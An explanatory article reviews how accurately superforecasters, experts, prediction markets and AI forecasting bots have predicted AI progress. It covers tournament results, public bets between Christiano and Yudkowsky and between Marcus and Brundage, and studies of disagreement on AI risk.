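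### How well people have forecast AI

The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, both superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI and climate. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology.

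The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared LEAP's forecasts and several others with events up to October 2026. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*.

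| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Superforecasters; experts (2022) | 2.3%; 8.6% | Yes, July 2025 |
| When will AI solve a famous open problem in mathematics? | Over 1,000 AI researchers (December 2024) | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| When will METR's time horizon, at 80% success, reach 3 hours? | Most LEAP forecasters | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
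| What will OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate be? | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| What will the best score on SWE-bench Verified be in mid-2025? | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |

The panel's experts made closer forecasts about mathematics than the researchers in the older survey. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

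Underestimates are clearly more common than overestimates here, but the mistakes in the table are not all independent. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, and anyone who guessed that it wouldn't was too low on mathematics, coding and revenue at once. Todd also has a stake in the conclusion, because he argued in 2025 that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030. He reports his own misses, though, including the 7% chance he gave to the mathematical breakthrough happening by the end of 2027.

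AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression. Four of five prominent public predictions it had settled by September 2026 were wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. Todd found that developments AI company leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo put actual progress at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, and later at about 75%.

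Todd writes that most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. There is therefore much stronger evidence that people underestimated AI's capabilities than that they underestimated its effect on the economy.

Across all 38 settled questions in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither beat a formula that simply continued existing trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

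Market prices are hard to beat as well. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AI forecasters, includes questions from prediction markets and shows the current price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. But the questions cover many subjects, so the result doesn't establish that markets are equally good on AI.

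### AI systems that forecast AI

AFP reported in October that AI systems took the top two places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines. No AI had won the contest before. The best AI in the spring Cup came third, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with the company that built that AI.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. People can therefore hold the top places in this contest and still lose the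 Cup, where the competition is different.

A statistical tie doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In the spring round, Metaculus measured a human lead of 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from a human lead of 4.87 to a bot lead of 2.37. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds that parity is likely, but its comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, which the institute adjusts statistically and plans to replace.

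An AI forecaster could be useful to both sides of an argument about AI, because anyone can ask it hundreds of questions cheaply and it has no bonus or book contract at stake. But its developer has an interest in the answers and chose the training that shaped them. Researchers could look for favouritism by asking models from several developers the same questions about each company's next release, then checking whether each model is too optimistic about its own developer. Averaging the models' forecasts wouldn't remove a mistake they all learned from the same text.

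Most of the contest questions also resolve within months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that AI has yet to demonstrate. A lawmaker would want to know how many serious incidents there will be if a safety law passes and how many if it doesn't, but only one of those forecasts will be tested. *Stižu superprognostičari* (Jutarnji list, 2026), a Croatian edition of an Economist article, raises the question of whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can pass. If there are, success at predicting next month's election is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict what 2040 will be like.

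### Bets between opponents

A public bet forces two people who disagree to find a question on which they expect different answers. In early 2022, Paul Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, said at least 16%. AI succeeded, which favours Yudkowsky's view of how suddenly AI would improve, but not by much. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of

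$$\frac{0.16}{0.16 + 0.08} \approx 67\%.$$

Both men had thought the event unlikely, so it couldn't do much to separate them.

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that within three years AI would correctly draw complicated scenes, such as a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder. He announced victory after three months, withdrew the claim when people disputed his judging, and won clearly in 2025. The bet settled whether AI could draw the scenes, but not whether it understands them, which many of the doubters cared about.

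Gary Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI can't do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. On money alone, Brundage's side makes sense only for someone at least 91% confident that AI will succeed, since $20/22 \approx 0.91$. But both men also get publicity, which may be worth more to them than the stakes. Whether AI has succeeded at some of the tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, will also depend heavily on who judges them.

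### Joint studies by people who disagree

Researchers can also have people with opposing views explain their forecasts to one another in the same study. The 2022 tournament did this partly to see whether they could persuade each other. Its results do little to show which side is right, because participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions was almost uncorrelated with how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100.

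A smaller study by the same institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 22 people. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. They were closer on the chance of severe harm from AI, including large falls in population or wellbeing, over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

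The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. Opponents can therefore agree on a fair test, accept the result and still disagree almost as much as before, because they disagree mostly about what happens after 2030.
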